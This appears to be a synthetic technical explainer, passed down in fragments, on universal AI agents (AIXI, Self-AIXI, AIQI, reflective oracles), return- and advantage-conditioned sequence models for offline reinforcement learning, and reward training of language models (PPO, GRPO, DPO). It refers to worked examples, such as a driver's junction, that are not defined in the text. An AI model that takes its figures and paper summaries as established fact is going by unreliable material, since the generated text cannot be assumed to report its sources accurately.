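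*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports a less clean division. The study recorded dopamine in two brain regions of rats that first learned to associate neutral cues with each other and later learned about rewards. In both regions, dopamine tracked errors in predicting cues as well as rewards. One region, the nucleus accumbens, is part of the ventral striatum, where Greenstreet and colleagues had found the reward signal. The two findings are compatible because the rats were predicting cues, not their own movements, but dopamine in the ventral striatum evidently carries more than errors about reward.

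## Idealised agents that predict their own actions

Active inference encodes preferences in the predictions. Another line of theory, which Marcus Hutter began in 2000, keeps the reward separate and describes how an agent with the best possible predictor should act. Even this agent needs a maximisation step, and later variants differ mainly in how much of the planning they replace with prediction.

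### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by considering every computer program that could have produced it. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability that a sequence starts with x is the total weight of the programs whose output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Suppose only two programs fit the routes a driver has taken so far. One is 10 bits long and predicts A next, and the other is 13 bits long and predicts B. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so A gets a probability of 8/9.

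If a 10-bit program produces the sequence, M(x) never falls below 2⁻¹⁰, so the total log loss is at most 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 nats, however long the sequence runs. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes M as outperforming all other predictors in a strong sense. No computer can calculate M exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more and no general method can identify them all.

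### AIXI

Hutter's agent, AIXI, extends this predictor to a world that responds to actions. At each step, the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. The candidate programs now read actions and print percepts:

ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The sum runs over the programs q that print e₁…e_m when given a₁…a_m. The double bar separates what the program prints from what it reads, so ξ is a world model. At step t, AIXI takes the action

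aₜ = argmax{aₜ} Σ{eₜ} max{aₜ₊₁} Σ{eₜ₊₁} … max{a_m} Σ{e_m} (rₜ + … + r_m) × ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m)

Here m is the last step, the braces show what each sum or maximum ranges over, and argmax means the action that gives the largest value. The formula sums over possible percepts, weighted by their probability, and takes the best action. ξ does not assign probabilities to actions.

The formula averages over percepts, so AIXI does not assume it will be lucky, and it would take route B at the junction if it knew the odds. The formula also chooses each later action given the earlier percepts, so AIXI needs no separate bonus for information, like the reward maximiser in the T-maze.

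By definition, AIXI maximises expected return under its prior, but the prior may be a bad one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a prior over all programs that makes it almost optimal. Suppose AIXI controls a robot, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior gives 99% of the weight to a world where the robot gets a reward of 0.1 per step for standing still but nothing ever again once it moves. The other programs share the remaining 1%. The expected reward for moving is then at most 0.01 per step, so AIXI stands still. It keeps receiving 0.1, as it would in the 99% world, and never finds out what reward it would have received for moving.

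### Self-AIXI

AIXI searches through all possible futures again at every step. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. Alongside the world model ξ, it has a self-model ζ, which is a mixture of policies:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) π(a | h)

The weight ω(π | h) of each policy π rises when that policy predicts the agent's actions well. Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest Q(h, a), the expected return if it takes a now and behaves afterwards as the self-model ζ predicts. This calculation maximises only once, over the current action. The chosen action becomes new data for ζ, which learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the next maximisation improves on that.

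Catt and colleagues tested computable approximations of both agents in five environments. Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two. They also proved that the expected gap in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero if the agent's own policy is in the class that ζ mixes over and is "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on how the agent would do after actions it does not normally take.

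Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the second condition essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives an example where it fails. An agent on an island would like to reach another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, and the self-model gives swimming a 40% probability, then jumping in looks worth 0.4, so Self-AIXI stays. If it did jump, it would compare swimming with sinking and swim, but it never jumps, so it never learns this about itself. AIXI's formula also takes a maximum over the actions available in the water, so AIXI values jumping at 1 and goes.

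Wyeth proposed a clearer condition, that the agent already predicts its own behaviour almost perfectly, but has since marked the proof as broken.

The same self-doubt can be useful. In another of Wyeth's examples, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms makes it malfunction. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it treats its future actions as a free choice. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it malfunctions in those rooms and stay out.

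### The grain-of-truth problem

The other assumption, that the self-model's class contains the agent's own policy, is also hard to satisfy. Suppose one of two routes, left or right, always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the robot does not know which is which. Its self-model contains only "always left" and "always right", with equal weight. The robot happens to go left first and receives no reward. Going left rules out "always right", so the self-model now predicts left with certainty. But the world model predicts a reward of 1 on the right, so the robot turns right, which its self-model had given zero probability.

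A Bayesian learner has a grain of truth if it assigns positive prior probability to the process that generates its data. Its predictions then converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities along the history it experiences. The robot lacked a grain of truth because maximising took it outside the class of policies it could predict.

Adding "switch after a failure" to the class would be enough here. In general, though, adding a policy changes the self-model, which changes the predicted returns and possibly the actions, so the agent may still be outside the larger class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop between two agents that predict each other. If each adds the other's best policy to its class, its own best policy may change. AIXI has this problem too. It is harder to compute than any environment in its class,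 so a world that contains a second AIXI lies outside the class.

The standard solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about the behaviour of any program, including those that query the oracle themselves. A program can query whether a given program will print A with a probability above 50%. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below 50%, and may answer at random if it is exactly 50%. Suppose a robot queries which of two routes it is more likely to take, and then takes the other. Any definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle names each route half the time, the robot also takes each route half the time. Neither route is then more likely, so the random answer is consistent.

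In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) consider all the policies that programs with such an oracle can compute. This class includes every computable policy and a mixture that gives positive weight to every policy in the class. It also includes a best response to that mixture, so maximising reward no longer requires a policy outside the class. They also prove that a suitable class exists for Self-AIXI, which satisfies the first of the two assumptions that Catt and colleagues needed.

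When Bayesian players of this kind repeat a known game with each other forever, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For example, in matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Players who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads about half the time, without being told to randomise. This requires all the players to share one oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify that assumption for people.

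### One mixture for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI has separate mixtures for itself and the world, so it learns about the world from its actions only through their effects. Hutter had already suggested in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treating the agent's actions as random variables from the same universal distribution as everything else. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) develops this idea as "joint AIXI", which applies Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and plans with the resulting percept probabilities. Each action changes the weights of the programs, since programs that predicted it gain weight over those that did not.

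They show that this predictor can fail in a simple world where each percept copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will copy the action, even though a person would spot the rule at once. Such sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would produce one. Its actions are harder to compute than anything in its class, so the usual convergence theorem cannot rule this out.

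Part of the problem is that Solomonoff's next-symbol probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to sum to 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic computable world, whatever actions are taken. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to worlds with chance events.

Meulemans and colleagues also use a single mixture, but its hypothesis class includes the agent. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. They get the grain of truth either from reflective oracles or from a new construction, the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that the programs in its own class can use.

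A universe can include other agents that run the same program, which matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent assigns probability q to the other player being an exact copy that will make the same choice. If the other player is not a copy, it cooperates half the time. Before choosing, the agent also considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect.

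expected payoff from cooperating = 3q + 1.5(1 − q)

expected payoff from defecting = 1q + 3(1 − q)

Cooperation is better when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. An agent with separate mixtures would predict a 50% chance that the other player cooperates, whatever it did itself. It would therefore expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and would defect for every q.

The agent with the single mixture treats its own action as evidence, the error that misled the robot about parcels. In this case, however, a copy's choice does match the agent's own. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because it counts only the effects of an action, and cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate.

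Meulemans and colleagues favour evidential decision theory, which counts what an action indicates as well as what it causes. One reason is that it makes cooperation possible. Another is that sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions, which makes conditioning on actions convenient but does not show that it is the right way to choose them.

They also prove that a prior favouring short programs always links an agent's policy to its environment. A program for a world with two similar agents can use the same code twice, so it is shorter and the prior gives it more weight. If their priors contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds as well as it can given its beliefs. These beliefs become accurate about what actually happens, but may remain wrong about what other actions would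 have led to.

### Predicting the return directly

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that predicts returns without a world model. For each possible action, AIQI predicts the return that will follow if it goes on behaving as it does. It takes the action with the highest predicted average return, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. At the junction, it would learn to predict returns of 1, 2 and 1, and would usually take B.

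The return over the next H steps is only known H steps later. AIQI therefore rotates through N separate predictors, where N is larger than H, so that the return each one last predicted is known before it predicts again. Each predictor's model class must contain the true distribution of returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's policy, which depends on the predictors, so the grain-of-truth problem recurs. Kim and Lee again suggest reflective oracles as a solution.

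If the grain-of-truth condition holds, AIQI's value eventually stays within a chosen margin ε of the best possible, with probability 1, in every environment in the class. No such guarantee holds for AIXI across all computable environments when ε is below 1/4, because AIXI never acts at random. For returns scaled between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, the theorem's conditions allow one random action in 1,000 steps. They also require 66-step returns rounded to 1,000 levels, and 104 predictors. Adding random actions to Self-AIXI gives it a similar guarantee without the "sensible off-policy" condition, because the agent then sometimes tries actions it would otherwise avoid and observes the results.

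But an islander that acts at random will also sometimes drown. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation. Once the agent has drowned, every policy earns zero, so the agent counts as optimal. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents with the strongest guarantees of eventual optimality are certain to die.

AIQI can also go wrong when it learns from records of someone else's behaviour, because it then predicts the returns that followed that behaviour. If most of the recorded islanders jumped in and sank, it would stay on the shore. AIXI can learn to act optimally from such records if any policy can, but AIQI may not.

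### From ideal agents to computable ones

None of these agents can run as defined. Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can print a series of approximations that converge to the right answers, but there is no way to tell how close the current approximation is. The theorems therefore do not guarantee how well an agent will perform after any given amount of computing. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* calls AIXI a "gold standard" for practical programs to approach, which is reasonable if AIXI's prior is sensible.

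Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as models of current AI systems that predict both actions and observations. These systems make the same kind of prediction, but the agents' guarantees may not apply to them, because nobody has shown that a trained network has a grain of truth about itself. A system that searches over a network's predictions does more computation than the network alone, so the network may be unable to represent the behaviour that the search produces. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computation, since an agent with unlimited computing power would never need a calculator or a scratchpad, though studying approximations may help.

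The failures apply to real systems more readily than the guarantees do. The islander's mistake involves only one multiplication, and a faster computer would not correct it.

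## Asking a sequence model for high-reward behaviour

The universal agent AIQI predicts the return that will follow each action and then compares the predictions. A sequence model can also learn the reverse, predicting the action that goes with a given return. The user enters a high return, and the robot carries out the action the model predicts.

### Return conditioning at the junction

This method, return conditioning, starts by labelling every recorded episode with its return, g. A network then learns to predict each recorded action from the situation and the label, with the same log loss as in behaviour cloning:

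minimise −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

After training, the user enters a request in place of the label. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that would result from unlimited data:

π(a | s, g) = π₀(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here π₀ is the policy that produced the recorded episodes, and P(g | s, a) is the probability that an episode returned g after action a in state s. Asking for g therefore raises the probability of actions that led to g more often than average.

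| Requested return | Recorded trips that paid this | Route the robot takes | Mean payment it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8%, all along C | C | 1 |
| 1 | 60%, all along A | A | 1 |
| 2 | 30%, all along B | B | 2 |
| 5 | 2%, all along C | C | 1 |

Requests for 1 and 2 work perfectly. After a request for 5, the robot always takes C and earns 1 per trip. This is less than the drivers' 1.3 and no better than what it earns after a request for 0. Exact conditioning on the exponential of the payment overrated C for the same reason.

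No recorded trip had a return of 3 or 10, so what the network does when asked for either depends on how it generalises. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the return obtained follows the return requested up to about the highest return in the data, then drops sharply when the request goes higher.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning and Decision Transformer

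In 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea and called it "upside-down reinforcement learning" because the return becomes an input instead of something to predict. Kumar, Peng and Levine published a similar method that year. Both methods were for agents that keep collecting new episodes. In 2021, Chen, Lu and colleagues applied the idea to fixed records with Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of network as a language model.

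*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method works. Each time step contributes three tokens to the sequence: the return still to come, the situation and the action. The network learns to predict the actions. To use the trained network, a user requests a total return, and the program subtracts each reward from that request as the reward arrives. A robot with three junctions ahead might start with a request for 6, and if the first route gives a reward of 2, the request drops to 4. Users generally set the first request above the highest theoretically possible return, although Wang and colleagues note that too high a request harms performance.

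The next table shows scores from Wang and colleagues' comparison on simulated walking robots, where a score of 100 matches an expert policy. Half the training data came from an expert policy and half from a mediocre one. CQL is an established method that learns action values, and SlimDT is Wang and colleagues' own variant of Decision Transformer.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | SlimDT |
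|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 55.2 | 86.8 | 91.6 | 94.2 |
| Hopper | 52.5 | 107.6 | 105.4 | 111.1 |
| Walker2d | 107.5 | 108.1 | 108.8 | 109.5 |

Behaviour cloning copies good and mediocre episodes alike, while the return label lets a model separate them. The transformer may matter less than the label. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) notes that Emmons and colleagues found a simple two-layer network could beat transformers at this task with a fraction of the compute.

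### When luck earned the return

Paster and colleagues show that even a modest request can go wrong. In their gambling example, the records contain three actions in equal numbers. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time, but loses so much otherwise that its mean is −2.5. The third never gives exactly 1. Two thirds of the episodes that earned 1 therefore contain the safe action and one third contain the gamble, so a model asked for 1 earns on average

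2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data would not help, because the failed gambles have a different label and never count against gambling when the request is 1.

They also prove when a request is reliable. Knowing that the episode will end with the requested outcome must not change the forecast of how the world responds to each action. At the junction, knowing that a trip paid 2 does not change the forecast for B, but knowing that a trip along C paid 5 raises the probability of a generous customer from 20% to 100%.

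Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound for worlds that are nearly predictable. Suppose that an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and that each action has one predictable result except with probability ε at most. Suppose also that at least a share α of the recorded episodes earned the requested return from the same starting point. If the program subtracts rewards as they arrive, then

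requested return − expected return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.5, the robot falls short by at most 0.4 out of a possible 10. If only 1% of the episodes earned the requested return, the limit rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the highest possible return. In a fully predictable world, ε is zero, and requesting the best achievable return gives an optimal policy. However, the user has to know that return, and the records have to include it.

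Sometimes no request makes the model choose the best action reliably. In a version of one of their examples, action 1 succeeds 90% of the time and action 2 succeeds 10% of the time, but the recorded policy chose action 1 only 10% of the time. Each action then accounts for half the recorded successes, so a model asked for success chooses each half the time and succeeds on 50% of attempts. That is much better than the recorded policy's 18%, but far below the 90% it would achieve by always choosing action 1. The only other recorded outcome is failure, and requesting that would not help.

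Standard tests mostly hid the problem because simulated walking robots and Atari games respond almost predictably, so Paster and colleagues built tests that involved more chance. One was a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, which the player wins by making a tile worth 128. Decision Transformer won 57% of its games, CQL 70% and their own method, ESPER, 81%. Decision Transformer did no better with all five million recorded steps than with 5% of them. Paster and colleagues also tested Connect Four against a partly random opponent, but the paper reports Decision Transformer's average return as 0.8 in its results table and at most 0.2 in the text, so this result is hard to use.

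ESPER sorts episodes into groups and labels each episode with the mean return of its group instead of its own return. The network that sorts them is trained to favour groupings that help to predict the actions but not the world's responses. At the junction, the groups would be the three routes, with labels 1, 2 and 1. A request for 2 would select B, and there would be no label of 5 to request. The sorting is the weak point because it needs a good model of the world's responses and can produce different groups in different training runs.

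### Joining parts of different episodes

Return conditioning can fail even without chance events, because the return label describes a whole episode. Suppose half the drivers who start at a depot do a nearby job that pays 1, and the other half drive to a market and take a road from there that pays nothing. Other drivers start at the market and take a different road, which pays 4. The best plan from the depot is to drive to the market and take the second road, but no recorded trip from the depot did this. A request for 4 at the depot matches no recorded trip, and a request for 1 sends the robot to the nearby job.

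Researchers call the missing skill "stitching". A method that works backwards from the last step can stitch, because it first finds that the market is worth 4 and then finds that driving there is worthwhile. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that return conditioning can fail to stitch even with infinite data.

Good episodes may also be too rare to learn from. In another of their examples, the first choice leads to one of two branches. Each good move on the better branch earns 1, but the recorded policy makes it only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, a good move earns 0.5, and the policy makes it half the time. A return of 3 takes three good moves in a row on the better branch (0.1% probability) or six on the worse one (1.6%), so a request for 3 favours the worse branch by about 16 to 1. To select the better branch, the request must be for more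 than the worse branch can earn. In a 20-step episode, such a return takes more than ten good moves in a row on the better branch, which happens less than once in ten billion episodes. A backwards method only requires each move to appear often enough in the data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw the same pattern with neural networks. They recorded random walks of a point on a plane, with a goal region in the middle surrounded by a ring of penalties. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so positive returns were very rare, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one. When they replaced this reward with one that rose gradually towards the goal, the models did well.

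Value-based methods clearly outperformed Decision Transformer on standard maze tasks that require stitching. Decision Transformer did better at handling a pen with a simulated robot hand with only 25 human demonstrations, but the value-based methods' performance recovered with 5,000 expert demonstrations. Return conditioning therefore looks most useful when the data are limited but good and the environment is predictable.

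### What later variants change

Wang and colleagues removed the return from SlimDT's token sequence and mixed it into the description of the situation. This shortens the sequence by a third, which in theory cuts running time to four ninths of what it was. Training and use are otherwise the same, so SlimDT adds no protection against luck and no new way to stitch. Its good scores come from D4RL, a benchmark collection whose tasks involve little chance.

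*DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the requested return with a forecast. One network predicts a summary of the future from the history, and the policy uses this summary to predict the action. This stage needs no rewards, but the forecast describes what usually happened in the records, so the policy can at best reproduce recorded behaviour, like the robot that sampled a payment from the overall forecast and then took the matching route. Improving on that behaviour requires the next stage, where a separate network estimates the value of each action under a new reward and guides further training. The reported gains over earlier variants were also measured on D4RL.

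Wang and colleagues list variants that address the two failures more directly. Some relabel the records with learned action values to help with stitching, and others condition on advantage to deal with luck. Both approaches bring back the value estimates that return conditioning avoids.

### Conditioning on advantage

Advantage conditioning replaces the return label with the action's advantage under the recorded policy. At the junction, only B has a positive advantage. If the training labels are "positive" and "negative", a request for "positive" therefore always selects B. A trip along C is labelled "negative" whether or not the customer was generous.

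It can also stitch. Suppose equally many drivers from each starting point pass through the market. The average return is then 2 from the market and 0.5 from the depot. At the depot, driving to the market has an estimated advantage of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while the nearby job has 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At the market, the better road has an advantage of +2 and the other −2. If "positive" means an advantage above 1, a robot that starts at the depot drives to the market, takes the better road and earns 4. With a threshold of zero, both choices at the depot count as positive, so the robot would still choose the nearby job half the time.

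All this requires labels that average over chance. If the company instead subtracted the drivers' average of 1.3 from each trip's actual payment, a lucky trip along C would be labelled +3.7. With a threshold of zero, this would do little damage, since the robot would take B on 94% of trips and C on 6%, for a mean payment of 1.94. With a threshold of 1, only the lucky trips along C would count as positive, and the robot would take C every time.

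### Guidance

A user may want to go further than the label alone, or less far. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, adapt a technique from image generation for this purpose and call the method CFGRL. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an action earns the label "good" is

P(good | s, a) = P(good | s) × π(a | s, good) / π₀(a | s)

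The factor P(good | s) is the same for every action. Multiplying the base policy by P(good | s, a) to the power w, and rescaling, therefore gives

π_w(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × [π(a | s, good) / π₀(a | s)]^w

With w = 0 this is the base policy, and with w = 1 it is the conditioned policy. Values of w above 1 exaggerate the difference between the two.

If the probability of the label is proportional to exp(A(s, a) / β), the result is

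π_w(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × exp(w A(s, a) / β)

For a single choice, this is the reward-weighted distribution with temperature β / w, because the advantage differs from the reward only by a constant. Doubling w therefore has the same effect as halving β. Over several steps, the formula gives only one round of improvement, because the advantage is calculated with the base policy choosing every action after the current one.

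Frans and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected return is never lower than the base policy's, as long as the probability of the label never falls as the true advantage rises. This holds because such labels shift probability towards actions with above-average value in every situation.

In theory, w has no effect on exact positive-or-negative labels, because raising 0 or 1 to any positive power leaves it unchanged. Frans and colleagues nevertheless found that varying w improved results, possibly because trained networks are inexact. For example, if the conditioned policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 10%, 88% and 2% when they should have been 0%, 100% and 0%, setting w = 2 would raise the probability of B to 99%.

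A robot's motor commands are continuous, so the program cannot multiply a list of probabilities. Diffusion and flow models generate a command by starting from random numbers and adjusting them step by step. The logarithm of the guidance formula is a weighted sum, so at each step the program can add 1 − w times the base policy's adjustment to w times the conditioned policy's adjustment. One network can compute both adjustments because it is trained with the label hidden in 10% of the examples. The user can change w without retraining the network.

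Frans and colleagues tested CFGRL against other ways of turning the same value estimates into a policy. It had the best or tied-best average score on 13 of 17 simulated tasks. They also tried it without value estimates, using a goal as the label. With w = 3, the success rate rose from 13% to 37% at moving a cube seen through a camera, and from 4% to 30% in a giant maze. The success rate fell slightly on a few other tasks.

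Larger values of w can make the policy choose actions that the data barely covers. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2025) uses a related formula that compares a policy with a version of itself that ignores the situation. The simulated humanoid did best with a power of about 1.1 to 1.2, and performance in the more complex tasks dropped sharply at 1.3.

### RECAP on real robots

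In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied advantage conditioning to a robot model of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence. The model turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They call the training method RECAP, and they presented the work at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026.

RECAP's value model uses the camera images and the instruction to predict a probability for each of 201 ranges of return. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a failed episode ends with a large penalty, so the return in a successful episode is minus the number of steps remaining. Training minimises the log loss on the observed returns, and the value is the mean of the predicted distribution.

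The advantage compares predictions made 50 steps apart. If the model predicts 400 more steps and then, 50 steps later, 320 more, the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction and its advantage is +30. This comparison can locate a mistake long before its consequences appear. In an example from Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a robot picks up an espresso machine's handled coffee filter at the wrong angle and later struggles to insert it. The predicted value should fall when the robot grasps the filter.

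The policy receives the result as the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before it generates a movement. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold for each task so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was reliable but slow, they raised it until only about 10% did. Training hides the label 30% of the time so that the same network can also supply the base policy for guidance. They normally use w = 1 and sometimes 1.5 to 2.5, because higher values can make movements too aggressive. (They write w as β, but a larger w moves the policy away from the base policy, whereas a higher temperature keeps it closer.)

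Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the value model and then the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, all labelled positive.
3. Run the robot and have people mark each episode as a success or failure. In some episodes, an expert takes over to correct mistakes, and these corrections always count as positive.
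4. Retrain both models on all the data for the task, starting again from the general versions of step 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 if necessary.

The tests covered folding laundry, making a double espresso and assembling cardboard boxes, with time limits from 200 to 600 seconds. The main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Compared with the policy after step 2, the final policy more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and the harder laundry task, which used button-up shirts. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the harder laundry task. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without interruption.

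Part of this improvement may come from the human corrections. The espresso training used 429 episodes with corrections and 414 without. The test with T-shirts and shorts avoids this ambiguity because it used only the robot's own attempts, 300 in each of two rounds, and throughput rose by 50%. For box assembly, throughput fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

Amin and colleagues also tried to stop the robot from making one mistake, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. They attribute this in the main text to reinforcement learning without corrections, but the appendix lists several hundred correction episodes for the same experiment.

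RECAP was compared with two other ways of training on the same T-shirt and shorts data. Advantage-weighted regression, which copies actions but gives better ones more weight, reached a reasonable success rate but worked more slowly than RECAP. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was stable only with very small changes to the policy and did not perform well. PPO normally trains on fresh episodes from the current policy, which are hard to collect on real robots, so this result is weak evidence about how PPO would perform where new episodes are easy to collect.

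None of the comparisons included a robot model conditioned on plain returns, so they do not measure how much RECAP gains from averaging over luck. The averaging is also incomplete. In the first training stage, the label depends on the difference between the actual return from the rest of the episode and the predicted value, so a lucky episode can still make a poor action look good. In the later rounds, the value model averages over what might happen after the next 50 steps, but luck within those steps still affects the label.

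## Training a sequence model on reward

With return or advantage conditioning, the user has to ask for good behaviour. Reward training changes the network's weights so that good behaviour becomes the default. For a language model, the usual target is again the reward-weighted distribution π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z, where y is a whole answer to a prompt and π₀ is the model before reward training. The normalising constant Z is a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible to compute, so practical methods work from sampled answers. They differ in which model generates the samples and in how they use the rewards to update the weights.

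### Policy gradients

A policy gradient method samples answers from the model in training and makes the better ones more likely. It rests on one identity:

gradient of Σ π(y) r(y) = average of r(y) × gradient of log π(y)

The average is over answers that the current model writes, so even a few samples give an unbiased estimate. Subtracting the mean reward from r(y) gives the advantage, and using it as the multiplier leaves the average unchanged and reduces the noise in the estimate.

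With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline subtracted, this is ordinary log-loss training on the correct answers alone, as Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. It improves on training with a fixed set of demonstrations because the model keeps generating new correct answers to train on.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, uses each batch of answers for several updates. After the first update, the model in training is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO tracks the difference with a ratio ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled, and maximises the average of

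min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.50. Raising it above 0.60 then brings no further gain. A second network, the value model, estimates the advantage A. Bias enters through errors in that network and through clipping, which discards part of the gradient.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from 2024, does without the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

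Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Every token in answer i gets the advantage Aᵢ. If a model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and only the first is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Reward | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | +1.73 | +0.0043 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.0029 |
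| 3 | 100 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.0014 |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.0007 |

On the first update, ρ is 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the four answers, so each token's weight is its answer's advantage divided by four times the answer's length. The update sums the gradients of the tokens' log probabilities, multiplied by these weights, which makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely.

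Answers 2 and 4 are equally wrong, but each token in the longer answer gets only a quarter of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets. DAPO, a 2025 revision of GRPO, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, as Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARMOR*. That total is 450 here, so every token in a wrong answer would get −0.0013, regardless of the answer's length.

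Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. In a large group, it doubles the gradient for a problem that the model solves half the time and multiplies it by 3.3 for one that it solves 10% of the time. If all the answers in a group fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 99.2% of the time.

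### Weighted imitation

Another method draws answers from the base policy, weights each by exp(r / β), and trains on them with the usual log loss. With enough samples, the weighted data follow π*, so a flexible enough network learns π*. This method needs no value model or clipping.

Methods such as STaR and RAFT keep only the high-reward answers and train the model to imitate them. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) interprets this filtering as approximating the same kind of reward-weighted target. With pass-or-fail rewards and β = 0.1, a correct answer has about 22,000 times the weight of a wrong one, so weighting answers by reward gives almost the same result as filtering them.

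The bias comes from having too few samples. A few high-scoring answers can dominate the weights, and a good answer that was never sampled contributes nothing. Luck can also distort the weights. For example, weighting each recorded trip at the junction by the exponential of its actual reward would again make the robot take route C too often.

### Regression on the log-ratio

The optimal policy satisfies one equation for every answer:

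β log (π*(y) / π₀(y)) = r(y) − β log Z

A regression method adjusts the model until this equation holds. Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so subtracting one answer's equation from another's cancels it.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this to recorded human choices between pairs of answers. It assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))). It replaces each reward with β log (π(y) / π₀(y)) and minimises the log loss on the recorded choices. With β = 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer rises from 50% to 53%.

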